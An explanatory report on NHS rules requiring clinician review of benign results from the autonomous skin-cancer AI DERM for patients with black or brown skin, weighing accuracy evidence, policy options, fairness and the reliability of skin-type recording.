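# Human review for patients whom an autonomous diagnostic AI has not been validated on

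## Background: an AI that discharges patients and the rule that limits it

An autonomous diagnostic AI is software whose result can determine what happens to a patient without a clinician looking at the case. Most medical AI only helps a doctor decide, for example by marking a scan or ranking a list. A prominent exception in the English National Health Service (NHS) is DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), made by the London company Skin Analytics. DERM classifies close-up photographs of moles and other skin lesions. When it is used autonomously, a benign result is enough to discharge the patient.

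National guidance makes an exception for people with black or brown skin. Until at least 2028, a clinician is to check each of their cases that DERM has labelled benign, a step called a second read, before the patient is discharged. Few people with darker skin get skin cancer in Britain, so there are few confirmed cases for measuring DERM's accuracy in this group. A group with so few confirmed cases is called an unvalidated subgroup. A routing rule sends such a group's cases to a clinician regardless of the AI's result.

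### The urgent skin cancer pathway

A GP in England who suspects skin cancer refers the patient to the urgent suspected skin cancer pathway, where the NHS aims to diagnose or rule out cancer within 28 days. According to the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and devices for the NHS, UK dermatology services receive 1.2 million GP referrals a year. About 60% are urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer, and only 6% of those end in a confirmed cancer. In England, GPs referred over 650,000 people to the pathway in 2023/24, and 120,000 of them had no answer within 28 days, according to NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology*.

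There are too few specialists for this volume. A national review in 2021 counted 659 consultant dermatologists in the English NHS and 159 full-time vacancies. At least ten trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals, had no consultant dermatologist. Urgent referrals also delay care for other patients. In mid-2024 dermatology had a backlog of 441,000 non-urgent appointments, some of them for painful inflammatory conditions such as psoriasis.

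Every patient with a suspicious lesion used to get a face-to-face appointment. Since 2022 the NHS has promoted teledermatology, in which a dermatologist assesses photographs instead of seeing the patient in person. This frees a clinic slot, but a dermatologist still has to look at every patient's photographs. When DERM is used autonomously, no dermatologist reviews the photographs of the patients it clears.

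### One patient's route

When a GP refers a patient with a changing mole on the forearm, the patient visits a hospital clinic or community centre, where a healthcare assistant, nurse or medical photographer photographs the mole using a smartphone and a dermoscopic lens, a magnifying attachment for examining skin. Staff first check that DERM can assess the lesion. DERM cannot assess lesions obscured by hair, a tattoo or a scar, or lesions on a palm, a sole, a nail or a mucous membrane. In the company's NHS data, about a quarter of lesions on the pathway were ineligible, and those patients go to a dermatologist by another route.

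The forearm mole is eligible, so its photograph goes to DERM's online platform. As NICE describes it, the algorithm is fixed and does not update itself as new cases come in. It gives the lesion one of seven labels. Three are the main skin cancers:

- melanoma, which causes more deaths than all other skin cancers together;
- squamous cell carcinoma, which spreads in up to 5% of cases;
- basal cell carcinoma, the commonest, which rarely spreads but can destroy the tissue around it.

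The three labels of intermediate severity are intra-epidermal carcinoma (a very early cancer, or Bowen's disease), actinic keratosis (a scaly patch of sun damage) and atypical naevus (an unusual-looking mole). The seventh label is benign. If a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM returns the more serious label.

If DERM gives any label except benign, an NHS dermatologist reviews the case remotely and decides what to do. If the label is benign and the service uses DERM autonomously, the patient leaves the urgent pathway without a clinician having looked at the picture, and receives the result with advice on when to seek help again.

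In a second read, a dermatologist checks the case before the patient is discharged. *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions for referral* (Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues, 2026), a University of York review of DERM for NICE, describes photography hubs where the second reader either agreed with the benign label and discharged the patient, or overturned it and urgently referred the patient to a hospital dermatologist. The reader may work for the NHS or for Skin Analytics, which charges £30 for a DERM assessment and £17 more for a review by its own dermatologist. Because the second reader sees only cases that DERM has cleared, a second read can catch a missed cancer but cannot prevent a needless referral.

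Clinicians use the term "safety netting" for arrangements to catch a missed diagnosis. Here it covers clinician review, advice to the patient, and follow-up. Clinician review happens before discharge and is the only one of the three that can prevent a wrong discharge. The advice, sent with the result, is to keep watching the lesion and come back if it changes. In follow-up, the hospital and the company look for cancers that have surfaced in people already discharged.

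A clinician in rural East Anglia described that last layer in the published consultation comments on NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions*. Staff there met Skin Analytics every quarter and investigated the cause of each known miss. Almost 9,000 cases since October 2021 included four known misses: one lentigo maligna (an early form of melanoma), two squamous cell carcinomas and one basal cell carcinoma. But the trust's dermatologists continued their second read until September 2024, so the count does not measure how well advice and follow-up work on their own.

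### What the accuracy figures mean

Walton and colleagues calculated DERM's accuracy from results that Skin Analytics supplied for two centres (Birmingham, and Chelsea and Westminster) between April 2022 and September 2023. For any malignancy, its sensitivity (the share of cancers it flags) was 96.1% and its specificity (the share of non-cancers it clears) was 65.4%. At those rates, DERM would miss 39 of every 1,000 cancers and flag 346 of every 1,000 lesions that were not cancer. A cancer counted as flagged if DERM gave it any malignant label, even the wrong one, and DERM often labelled basal cell carcinomas as something more serious. For triage, that error matters less than a miss because the patient still reaches a dermatologist.

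Neither percentage shows how many patients go home with a cancer, because that also depends on how many had one to begin with. The York team therefore worked out where autonomous use would send everyone. They assumed that melanomas, squamous cell carcinomas and rarer malignancies need an urgent referral, that basal cell carcinoma and Bowen's disease need a routine one, and that everyone else can go home or have treatment locally. Their percentages come to these counts for every 10,000 patients whom DERM assesses:

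| | Needed a referral | Did not need one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referred | 1,710 | 3,060 | 4,770 |
| Discharged or treated locally | 80 | 5,150 | 5,230 |
| Total | 1,790 | 8,210 | 10,000 |

So about 5,230 people avoid a referral, including 80 who should have been referred. Most of the 80 have a basal cell carcinoma, for which a delay is usually less dangerous. The York report gives two slightly different figures for the dangerous cancers. Its table shows a missed urgent referral for 0.3% of patients, or 30 in 10,000, while its text gives 0.2% of lesions, or 20 in 10,000. Rounding may explain the difference. The table's separate entries for missed urgent and missed routine referrals add up to 90, not 80.

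NHS England expects fewer discharges, around 30% of cases. At least part of the gap arises because the York calculation leaves out lesions that DERM cannot assess and assumes that people with actinic keratoses and atypical moles are not referred. In a working service, patients given those labels are referred to a dermatologist. The figure of 5,230 therefore overestimates how many people in 10,000 referrals would be discharged without a clinician seeing their pictures.

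Negative predictive value is the share of cleared cases that are free of cancer. In the York table it is 5,150 out of 5,230, or 98.5%. *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, by McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, reports higher values from the company's surveillance data, 99.5% for all skin cancers and 99.9% for melanoma. Both results can be right, because negative predictive value rises as cancer becomes rarer, even if the test itself is no better.

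Suppose that 1 in 200 lesions in a group is cancer and that DERM performs as it did in the York figures. Of 10,000 lesions, it would clear about 6,500 and miss 2 of the 50 cancers, for a negative predictive value above 99.9%. If it missed half the cancers instead, the negative predictive value would still be about 99.6%. In a group where skin cancer is rare, as it is among people with black or brown skin in Britain, a high negative predictive value therefore does not prove that the AI can recognise the disease.

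All these measures need a reference standard, the diagnosis that counts as true. Biopsy is the best one, but doctors don't biopsy every harmless-looking mole. For most lesions that doctors judged non-malignant, the York team had to rely on a dermatologist's opinion. If DERM and the dermatologist both mistook a melanoma for a harmless mole, the case would count as a correct discharge. Walton and colleagues thought this might make the accuracy figures slightly wrong. The narrow margin around the sensitivity, 95.4% to 96.8%, allows for chance but not for such errors. Walton and colleagues also rated the published accuracy studies of DERM at high risk of selection bias, because the studies excluded many lesions (between 15.6% and 27.4% where reported) that clinics would normally have to deal with.

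Dermatologists miss cancers too, so the 80 wrong discharges are not all extra harm. NICE considered two studies that compared DERM with doctors. In one, DERM's sensitivity was 94.0%, against 97.0% for teledermatology. In the other, it was 96.0%, against 93.8% for dermatologists seeing patients in person. The margins of error overlapped in both studies. NICE's committee saw no evidence that DERM was less sensitive than the doctors, though neither study tested whether they were equivalent.

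None of this establishes how accurate DERM is on dark skin. Researchers usually sort patients by Fitzpatrick skin type, a six-point scale of how skin reacts to sun that is often used as a proxy for skin colour. Lesions on types 5 and 6, which are brown and black skin, made up only about 3% of those with a confirmed diagnosis in the evidence NICE considered in 2024. DERM missed no cancers among them, but there were too few to be conclusive, so the figures above mainly describe how DERM performs on white skin.

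### How the rule came about

NICE at first advised against routine use of DERM for any patient. *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), its August draft, would have allowed DERM only in research and only with funding from outside the core NHS budget. The committee pointed out that, with a sensitivity of 95% for melanoma, DERM could miss 1 melanoma in 20 and those patients would be discharged. It accepted that having a dermatologist check each benign result could lower that risk, but doubted that the service would then save dermatologists any time. It also asked for more research on black and brown skin.

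The consultation closed on 25 September 2024. NHS England, which runs the health service nationally, asked for conditional approval instead. In its comments to NICE, it said the profession was divided but agreed that an uncontrolled rollout of the autonomous tool would be wrong. It proposed informed consent, compulsory data collection and human review while services introduced the software.

NICE changed its recommendation after a dispute over procedure. A panel considered requests for a resolution, which is NICE's process for complaints that it has broken its own published methods. The panel examined whether the committee had properly weighed users' experience, the likely benefits and risks, and the steps that could make DERM safe to use while data were collected. It decided that the committee had not followed NICE's framework for early assessments, and would have recommended DERM if it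 had. NICE amended the recommendations to match, which is why the final document contains a favourable recommendation alongside a committee discussion with many doubts about capacity and cost.

NICE published that guidance on 1 May 2025. During a three-year evidence generation period, hospitals may use DERM within teledermatology services and pay for it from core NHS funds, provided the company arranges for the missing evidence to be collected. To reduce the risk of missed cancers, the guidance calls for regular monitoring and for "a healthcare professional review for people with black or brown skin". For everyone else, it lists clinician review among additional protocols to use "when necessary".

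NHS England turned this into two instructions. A hospital new to DERM should consider a second read for all its patients at first, and can move to autonomous use once it is confident in how its staff are using the system. For patients with black or brown skin, the second read should continue for the full three years, however well the hospital is doing.

NICE revised the documents on 17 March 2026. It says the recommendations are unchanged apart from a new reference number, HTG746. The accompanying *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025) now defines people with black or brown skin as those with Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6. The plan also allows the company to ask for more time if data collection runs late, so 2028 is the earliest date for NICE's review, not a fixed end to the second read.

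The number of patients the rule could affect has grown. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that DERM would go live that autumn in all 18 trusts of NHS England's South East region, covering another 9 million people. Twenty-five English trusts already used it. The rollout is planned to last three years, well past May 2028, when the evidence generation period is due to end.

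### A limit set by guidance

DERM's certification, as NICE and the company describe it, does not require the second read. When NICE published its draft in August 2024, DERM had a UK mark in class IIa, a middle risk class for medical devices. Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* dates the announcement of DERM's European class III mark to 6 February 2025, three months before the final guidance. Class III is the highest risk class, and the company says the mark allows DERM to make clinical decisions on skin cancer without oversight. The intended use NICE sets out covers adults with suspected skin cancer, with or without a clinician's review, and is not restricted by skin type. Discharging a patient with type 6 skin on DERM's result alone would therefore be within the device's certified use.

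The restriction is guidance from NICE and NHS England. NICE expects clinicians to take its guidance "fully into account", but leaves them responsible for decisions that suit the individual patient. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* goes further and tells hospitals that the measures are "guidance only and can be considered at a local level". That is true of NICE guidance in general, but it understates the position here because NHS England has separately recommended the same review for the whole three years. A trust that dropped the review would be going against both bodies, and would presumably have to explain itself if a discharged patient turned out to have melanoma.

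The rule is technically easy to follow. The company's platform can automatically pick out patients with type 5 or 6 skin whom DERM would otherwise discharge and send their cases to an NHS or company clinician. Skin Analytics says these patients make up 2 to 4% of all patients.

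## Choosing what to do about a group with too little evidence

### How thin the evidence is

By late 2024, DERM had assessed 1,981 lesions on skin of Fitzpatrick types 5 and 6 and had flagged all 27 of the cancers that doctors found among them, according to Skin Analytics' comments on NICE's draft guidance. Those 27 cancers are a very small sample for estimating how often DERM misses one, and the other 1,954 lesions don't add to it because sensitivity depends only on the cancers.

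If DERM's true sensitivity on dark skin is *s* and each cancer is an independent trial, the chance of flagging all 27 is *s*^27. That chance is about one in four at a sensitivity of 95%, about 6% at 90%, and about one in 400 at 80%. The lower end of an exact 95% interval is the sensitivity at which the chance is 2.5%, so *s* = 0.025^(1/27), or 87.2%. Flagging 27 out of 27 is therefore compatible with a true sensitivity from about 87% to 100%. For patients of all skin types, the company reported 3,608 cancers flagged out of 3,708, which is enough to estimate sensitivity to within about half a percentage point either way.

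Evidence is too thin when the plausible range includes values at which a sensible service would choose differently, as it does for types 5 and 6. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas and colleagues, 2023) gives the targets behind DERM's settings as at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma and squamous cell carcinoma, and at least 90% for basal cell carcinoma. A tool that caught 87% of these cancers would fall short of both targets.

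The range is probably wider than it looks, for two reasons. First, Skin Analytics did not tell NICE how many of the 27 cancers were melanomas. In the company's data for all patients, about 18% of cancers were melanomas. If the same share applied here, there would be five, and detecting all five is compatible with a sensitivity for melanoma as low as 48%. Second, the count leaves out any cancer that both DERM and a dermatologist judged harmless. One such case would change the result to 27 out of 28 and reduce the lower limit to 82%.

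Data on more cancers would narrow the range, but slowly. A clinician at one DERM site gave NICE an earlier count of 19 out of 19, for which the lower limit is also 82%. Eight more cancers raised that limit by only five percentage points. The section on ending the review discusses how many more would be needed.

The peer-reviewed data are even more limited. Thomas and colleagues, some of whom worked for Skin Analytics, followed DERM at hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk from July 2021 to October 2022. DERM assessed 159 lesions on skin types 5 and 6, of which 94 had a final diagnosis. Only one was a skin cancer, a basal cell carcinoma. DERM correctly referred it, along with an intra-epidermal carcinoma and an actinic keratosis. Three others were atypical moles awaiting an in-person appointment. The remaining 88 were benign, and DERM cleared just 39 (44%) of them.

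That is fewer than one would expect from DERM's results across all skin types. The old version cleared 41 to 49% of benign lesions, and the new version, which the hospitals adopted partway through, cleared 70 to 73%. Of the 94 lesions on darker skin, the old version assessed 30 and the new one 64. At the overall rates, DERM would have cleared about 58 of the 88 benign ones, 19 more than it did. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a gap that large, but staff left skin type blank for just over half of the Birmingham lesions, so the 94 may not be typical. If the pattern is real, DERM raises more false alarms on darker skin. That may make it less likely to miss a cancer there, but it also means that fewer of these patients would be discharged early, even if nobody required a second read.

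Other sources add little evidence. Unity Insights and the University of Surrey, which evaluated DERM for the government and the NHS, found that it had correctly classified every confirmed cancer in skin types 5 and 6. Patients with these skin types made up only 4.1% of cases, and the evaluators wanted further analyses to confirm the result. The comparison between skin types is described as exploratory in a summary of the evaluation from NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership covering Kent, Surrey and Sussex. According to NICE's *Committee discussion*, one of the two studies that compared DERM with doctors included no people with black skin, and they made up 1% of participants in the other.

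A service also cannot use evidence from other software to fill the gap. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Applications on a Diverse Skin Image Set* tested ChatGPT and three phone apps on 34 images from each of three bands of skin colour. They named the right condition for 25% of images of skin types 1 and 2, and 18% of images of types 5 and 6. Their sensitivity for cancer did not differ significantly between the bands, but with so few images only a very large difference would have been significant. The study is a reason to check accuracy on dark skin, but it does not show how accurate DERM is, because the apps it tested are general-purpose and much weaker.

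The manufacturer, Skin Analytics, tells clinicians in its *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) that it has evaluated DERM mainly on skin types 1 to 4 and that they should use it "with caution" on other skin. NICE, however, describes the evidence as coming mainly from types 1 to 3. The review rule therefore excludes type 4 even though the evidence for it is only somewhat better than for types 5 and 6. In the study by Thomas and colleagues, type 4 accounted for 280 of the 8,571 lesions with a final diagnosis, about three times as many as types 5 and 6 together.

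### Five possible responses

A health service that finds itself with a gap like this has roughly five choices.

| Option | Who gains | Who bears the risk | Evidence about the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the AI from everyone until the data exist | Patients whose cancer the AI would have missed and a doctor would not | Everyone waiting for a dermatologist | Only what research studies can recruit |
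| Exclude the group from the AI | Patients with lighter skin, and the service | The excluded group, if the human route is slower or less accurate | None |
| Run the AI, but review the group | Patients with lighter skin, and the service; the group keeps a human check | The group, through extra waiting and needless appointments | The AI's label and a clinician's opinion for every case |
| Review everyone | Patients of any skin type whose cancer the AI missed | Patients waiting for the dermatologists' time | The same, and also for every other group |
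| Let the AI discharge everyone, and monitor | The service, and patients who get a quick all-clear | Members of the group whose cancer the AI misses, at an unknown rate | Slow and patchy, since a miss comes to light only if the patient returns |

NICE's draft of August 2024 would have confined DERM to research, withholding it from almost everyone. Many respondents to the consultation thought this was the wrong way to get data on dark skin. Skin Analytics pointed out that Black and Asian patients account for less than 0.5% of skin cancers diagnosed in the UK, so a meaningful sample would take far longer than the two years it expected NICE to allow. A University of Birmingham team that studies AI in healthcare agreed that more evidence was necessary, but called it extremely difficult to generate and wanted the NHS to collect it after deployment. If NICE insisted on having the data first, the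 team asked it to explain how anyone could get them. One member of the public said that most people in Britain are white and that the technology should not wait for data on black or brown skin.

The record of the earlier studies supports the Birmingham team, because research that recruits almost nobody with black skin will not close the gap, however long everyone else waits. Waiting also delays savings in clinicians' time. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports on 8,391 patients whom two hospital sites managed with autonomous AI. The sites discharged 31% and 25% of patients without a clinician's review, and the researchers estimated that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing people in person.

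One consultee, a co-author of a study comparing DERM with teledermatology, proposed excluding the group for now, so that the NHS would use AI only for skin types where there is already good evidence. The consultee argued that skin cancer is so rare in non-white skin that a proper accuracy study would be enormous and might be possible only at national level, and that doctors' own accuracy on dark skin needs the same research. NICE added some of this detail to its guidance but did not adopt the proposal.

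Skin Analytics objected that excluding patients with dark skin would worsen existing inequalities, for two reasons. The first is that these patients would lose access to a highly sensitive test. This argument holds only if DERM is better than a dermatologist at finding cancer on dark skin. The company told NICE that no figures exist for dermatologists' accuracy on dark skin, and argued from these patients' worse outcomes that it was unlikely to match DERM's record. The second reason is that DERM frees dermatologists to see people on the routine waiting lists, where Black and Asian patients with skin cancer are more likely than white patients to end up. But DERM would free those appointments even if it assessed no patients with dark skin, so this is an argument against withholding DERM from everyone, not against excluding 3% of patients. Exclusion would certainly stop the supply of data on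 these patients, which would leave the group unvalidated for good.

NHS England proposed a "dual-pathway" in which DERM assesses patients with skin type 5 or 6, and a dermatologist at the hospital's own teledermatology clinic also reviews their images. NHS England accepted that this saves no time on these patients, but it lets the NHS keep collecting outcomes without putting their care at risk. The Birmingham team had made a similar suggestion of close monitoring and possibly a second read. So had a clinician at a hospital already using DERM, who thought that sending these patients to teledermatology would not harm their care or experience. NICE replied that its committee agreed with NHS England's approach, which became the recommendation.

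For the individual patient, the dual pathway and exclusion are similar, because a dermatologist decides the outcome in both. In the dual pathway, the dermatologist also sees DERM's label beside the photograph, which might help or mislead them, and the NHS gets a record of what DERM would have done. That record is almost the only reason to prefer the dual pathway to exclusion, so a hospital that runs the review without logging the results gains very little from it.

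The British Association of Dermatologists wanted to keep the second read more generally. It told NICE that there was too little evidence to remove it safely, and asked for data on the accuracy of benign diagnoses, the cost of missed diagnoses, and whether patients would accept being told just "benign" or go back to their GP to ask what the lesion was. It also wanted any costing to ensure equal safety and accuracy for patients with dark skin. NICE responded on the second read by citing its committee's view that DERM would not miss more cancers than a dermatologist. It thanked the association for the point about dark skin but did not otherwise respond to it.

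The lay members of NICE's committee tended to agree with the dermatologists. NICE records that they preferred in-person examinations, which they saw as more thorough, and worried about AI working without a clinician so early in its use. They also expected that people cleared by software alone might not believe the result and would go back to their GP. Several respondents thought the lay members had compared the wrong options. One clinician said the fair question was whether they would rather be assessed in one or two weeks or wait several months to see somebody.

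Reviewing everyone is the safest of the five options for a patient who is already being imaged, and by far the most expensive. If DERM clears about 30% of patients, which is close to the discharge rates at the two sites in the HealthDay report, reviewing every cleared case means 3,000 second reads for every 10,000 patients. Patients with skin types 5 and 6 make up about 3% of the total, so reviewing only their cleared cases means about 90 second reads, and probably fewer because DERM often flags benign lesions on dark skin. NICE's *The technologies* lists a charge of £8.20 when NHS staff review a case, so reviewing everyone would cost £24,600 and reviewing only types 5 and 6 about £740. The dermatologists' time matters more than the fee, since saving that time is the reason for using DERM.

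Skin Analytics came closest to the last option. It proposed using DERM on black and brown skin under its normal surveillance of results, with lesions on the palms and soles and under the nails still going to a dermatologist. If DERM's true sensitivity on dark skin were 87%, it would miss three or four of the next 27 cancers. A dermatologist doing a second read could catch these before the patients leave. With monitoring alone, those patients would all go home, and the service would learn of each mistake when the cancer had grown enough for the patient to return.

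### Does the case for reviewing one group hold up?

The argument that won was roughly that clinicians should review patients with dark skin, and DERM may discharge the rest, because nobody knows how accurate DERM is on dark skin and a wrong discharge can do grave harm. The other reasons were that a clinician's review would catch some of the mistakes and supply the missing evidence, and that the NHS could afford it because the group is small.

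The premise about accuracy is sound. NICE acknowledged that the company's clean record suggested equal accuracy on dark and white skin, but its committee thought the numbers were too small to rely on, and the interval above supports that judgement. Evidence is also thin for other groups who seldom get skin cancer, such as adults under 30. The best reason for requiring a review for patients with dark skin but not for these groups is that skin colour changes the picture DERM has to classify. The low clearance rate in Birmingham and West Suffolk is weak evidence that DERM behaves differently on dark skin.

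The premise about harm is harder to assess because it depends on whose risk one counts. According to national figures cited by Skin Analytics, 6.6% of white patients on the urgent pathway have skin cancer, compared with 0.4% of Black and of Asian patients. If DERM assessed 10,000 white patients, 660 would have cancer, and at its overall sensitivity of 96.1% it would miss about 26 of them. Among 10,000 Black or Asian patients, 40 would have cancer, and DERM would miss about 5 even at the pessimistic sensitivity of 87%. Its sensitivity for Black or Asian patients would have to fall to around 36% before they were as likely to go home with a missed cancer as white patients are now. Ethnic groups correspond only roughly to skin types, but a gap this large would remain after substantial adjustment for that.

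So if the only aim were to limit each patient's chance of a wrong discharge, the NHS would have more reason to review white patients. The comparison reverses among people who have cancer. At 87% sensitivity, DERM would label 13 in 100 cancers on dark skin as benign, against 4 in 100 overall, and patients with cancer on dark skin already tend to be diagnosed later. Counting only people with cancer seems the better way to judge whether a test is fair, because the pathway is meant to find their cancer, however rare it is in their group. But the case for the rule then rests on fairness and on uncertainty about DERM, since a patient with dark skin is less likely than a white patient to be wrongly discharged.

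NICE notes that lesions on the palms and soles are more common in people from Black and Asian ethnic groups and carry a higher risk of cancer. DERM cannot assess these lesions, so a dermatologist sees them anyway. Some of the cancers that matter most to this group are therefore not among the 27 and are not at risk of being discharged autonomously, as long as the person taking the photographs applies the exclusion correctly.

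A second read by a clinician can help patients with darker skin even if clinicians are also less accurate on it, as Skin Analytics maintains. NICE agrees that cancer is harder to detect on darker skin. But the clinician's read is added to DERM's, so it helps as long as the clinician notices some of what DERM missed. NICE's outside assessors estimated that a review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which means that readers catch three in five of DERM's misses. If they did as well on dark skin, a true sensitivity of 87% would become 95%. If they caught only three in ten, it would become 91%. There would be no gain if dermatologists missed the same lesions as DERM. A second read also leads to more needless appointments, which later sections weigh.

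Human review quickly produces evidence about false alarms, but evidence about sensitivity builds slowly because it depends on cancers, and few of the reviewed cases are cancers. A clinician from one of the first hospitals to use DERM thought it would take many years to gather enough cancers. Expecting the review to settle the matter within NICE's three years is therefore not a good reason to adopt it.

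Even if every premise holds, the rule still sorts patients by skin colour, and a public service needs a good reason to do that. If two people with similar moles come to the same clinic on the same morning, DERM can discharge the white patient straight away, while the Black patient must wait for a dermatologist and may attend a needless appointment. The Black patient did nothing to cause the gap in the evidence. The rule also gives the two patients different choices. NHS England says that patients may refuse autonomous assessment and join a list for a human one, so white patients can choose either route, but the rule gives patients with type 5 or 6 skin no right to choose the machine.

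NICE explains in its equality section that it wants the review because skin cancer is harder to detect in black or brown skin and is diagnosed later, and because there is less data. It does not discuss whether being treated differently is itself a disadvantage. The rule can still be defended, because it distinguishes patients by skin type only where the evidence does, and it adds a safeguard without taking any care away. Treating everyone identically would not be equal, since white patients would get a test of known accuracy and Black patients one of unknown accuracy.

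This defence comes with obligations. If a lack of evidence is the reason for the review, the NHS should apply the same standard to type 4, or show that type 4 meets it. The review must be quick enough to remain a safeguard, and must end once the data are good enough. Patients should be told why a doctor is checking their case. A hospital that finds the sorting unacceptable can review everybody instead, as NHS England suggests new sites do at first, but this requires about thirty times as many reads.

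### What patients and the public want

The largest study of preferences in Britain is a discrete choice experiment by Owain Jones and colleagues, published in the *British Journal of Cancer* in September 2026. More than 2,300 GPs, patients and members of the public chose repeatedly between AI tools for detecting skin cancer, and the researchers used these choices to work out how much each feature of the tools mattered. According to University of Bristol's *People want AI skin cancer checks to be safe* (2026), the tools differed in accuracy, cost, where people would use them, whether clinical guidelines recommended them, and the range of skin tones on which their makers had developed and tested them.

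Every feature influenced participants' choices, but accuracy had by far the most influence. All three groups cared most about avoiding missed cancers, GPs even more than the others. Participants strongly supported developing and testing the tools on a wide range of skin tones. They also preferred a tool that a professional uses in a GP surgery to one that patients use at home, which the researchers connect with wanting to be able to talk to a human clinician.

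*The application of Artificial Intelligence (AI) to the triage of suspicious skin*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis from January 2025, also contains a discrete choice experiment with GPs, patients and the public. It reports much the same order of priorities, with avoiding missed cancers first and testing on all skin tones and few false alarms also important. The two experiments have such similar designs that they may share data, so they should not count as independent confirmation. In interviews for the thesis, people said they would prefer to start with a human in the loop. The thesis also reviewed earlier studies and found that most of the images used to develop and test such software came from people with light skin.

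These preferences fit a second read better than unreviewed discharge. They also count against exclusion, since a tool that is never used on dark skin will never have a record on it. But the experiment concerned tools for GP surgeries and homes, before any referral to hospital, and nobody asked the participants whether one group should have a review when others do not. The features that the University of Bristol lists also don't include waiting time, which is the main thing patients would trade for a human check. One respondent to NICE's consultation, who faced a wait of up to six weeks for an in-person appointment, would always choose DERM within a week.

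People seem more willing to accept an autonomous decision when they are offered one in a clinic than when they consider the idea in the abstract. Walton and colleagues found substantial resistance among patients and clinicians to AI with no dermatologist involved. But 86% of patients at the two hospital sites in the HealthDay report consented to an autonomous decision, and NHS England told NICE that 99.95% had consented at one trust. Patients in the earlier evaluation by Unity Insights and the University of Surrey reported high satisfaction, but this is weaker support for autonomous use because staff had generally told them that a dermatologist would also look at their images.

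The Birmingham team held a workshop on AI for skin cancer and raised with patients the possibility that the software might perform differently across skin tones. Most of the patients were keen for the NHS to introduce the software, with a closely monitored pathway for people with darker skin during the introduction and for some time afterwards. In its comments to NICE, the team did not report how many people attended or how many had dark skin.

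## Recognising the patients whom the rule covers

### Who records skin type, and when

The second read depends on the skin type that staff enter before DERM runs. At the imaging clinic, staff take the patient's consent and medical history before DERM assesses the photographs, according to Skin Analytics' *The world's most advanced AI skin cancer pathways*. If the photographer enters type 4 for a patient whose skin is type 5, and DERM labels the mole benign, the patient goes home without a review and nothing alerts the hospital to the error.

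In *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, Thomas and colleagues describe how hospitals in Birmingham and West Suffolk recorded skin type. A clinical photographer or healthcare assistant assessed it together with the patient, but recording it was optional. Birmingham staff left the field blank for 62.7% of lesions under the first version of DERM and 34.9% under the second. West Suffolk staff left it blank for one of 1,351 lesions. Both hospitals used the same software, so the difference probably came from local habits.

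Among lesions for which Birmingham staff recorded a skin type, types 5 and 6 made up 1.6% in the first period and 3.6% in the second. If the same shares applied to the lesions with no recorded type, about 79 of those were on skin of type 5 or 6, nearly as many as the 88 that staff recorded. No patient missed a review at the time, because a dermatologist was checking every benign result. In an autonomous service, a patient with no recorded skin type could be discharged without review unless the service treats the missing type as a reason for one.

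### What the Fitzpatrick scale measures

The scale dates from 1975 and classifies skin by its susceptibility to sunburn and skin cancer, according to *Skin Phototype Classification with Machine Learning Based on Broadband Optical Measurements*. Doctors first used it to set doses of ultraviolet light for phototherapy. Type 1 skin always burns and never tans, while type 6 never burns and tans deeply. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* explains that the scale was originally designed only for non-Hispanic white people. Types 5 and 6 were added later. The scale correlates poorly with measured skin colour.

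The rule, however, covers people with black or brown skin, and NICE's *Recommendations* mention types 5 and 6 only in the list of evidence still needed. The two descriptions cover slightly different groups. Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 patients at an American cancer centre, with roughly equal numbers of each Fitzpatrick type, for *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*. A dermatologist assigned the type from a questionnaire about burning and tanning. Two of the 19 Black participants and one of the four Asian participants were assigned type 4, and one of the 38 white participants was assigned type 5. A hospital that gave a second read only to types 5 and 6 would leave out the two Black patients, although NICE's wording plainly covers them.

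### How well people and instruments agree

Weir and colleagues also compared the Fitzpatrick scale with other ways of describing skin, including the Monk scale, a set of ten colour swatches that a rater holds against the skin. Two raters working independently reached a kappa of 0.75 on the Monk scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A colorimeter, which measures colour at the skin's surface, was far more consistent, with an intraclass correlation of 0.98 out of 1 across three readings of the same spot. When the researchers plotted these readings, the Fitzpatrick types overlapped more than the Monk shades did, especially types 4 to 6, where the rule's cutoff falls.

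Agreement is worse when people judge from photographs. In *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026), annotators using the Monk scale chose exactly the same shade 38.8% of the time and shades within one step of each other 88% of the time. The paper cites earlier dermatology studies with exact agreement below 40% on scales of six to eight tones. An error of one step hardly matters for most purposes, but between types 4 and 5 it determines whether a clinician reviews the case.

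Weir and colleagues asked users of a phone app to guess Fitzpatrick type from close-up lesion images, and 55.8% of the labels matched the type assigned in the clinic. Agreement was 79.6% for type 6 but only 36.1% for type 4, the lowest of any type. Raters who used the Monk scale on ordinary white-light photographs also judged skin to be 0.7 of a shade lighter, on average, than raters who saw the patient. A hospital that fills in blank skin-type fields from photographs would therefore tend to move patients out of the group that gets a review.

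Patients' ratings of their own skin tone are only moderately reliable. *Validity of a Self-Assessment Skin Tone Palette Compared to a Colorimeter* describes a Norwegian study in which women rated their skin on a ten-point scale on two occasions, with a reliability of 0.59. It also describes a study of students in Philadelphia, in which the correlation between self-ratings and lightness measured by an instrument was 0.70, ignoring the sign, which leaves about half of the variation unexplained.

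None of these studies shows how often NHS photographers record type 5 or 6 skin as a lighter type, which is the error rate that matters most for the rule.

### Alternatives to the Fitzpatrick scale

A spectrophotometer measures how much light the skin reflects at different wavelengths. Researchers often turn readings from such instruments into an individual typology angle, which *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) defines as

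ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

where L* is lightness and b* is the position between blue and yellow. Higher angles mean lighter skin. With b* at 15, for example, skin with a lightness of 65 has an angle of 45 degrees, and skin with a lightness of 40 has an angle of about −34.

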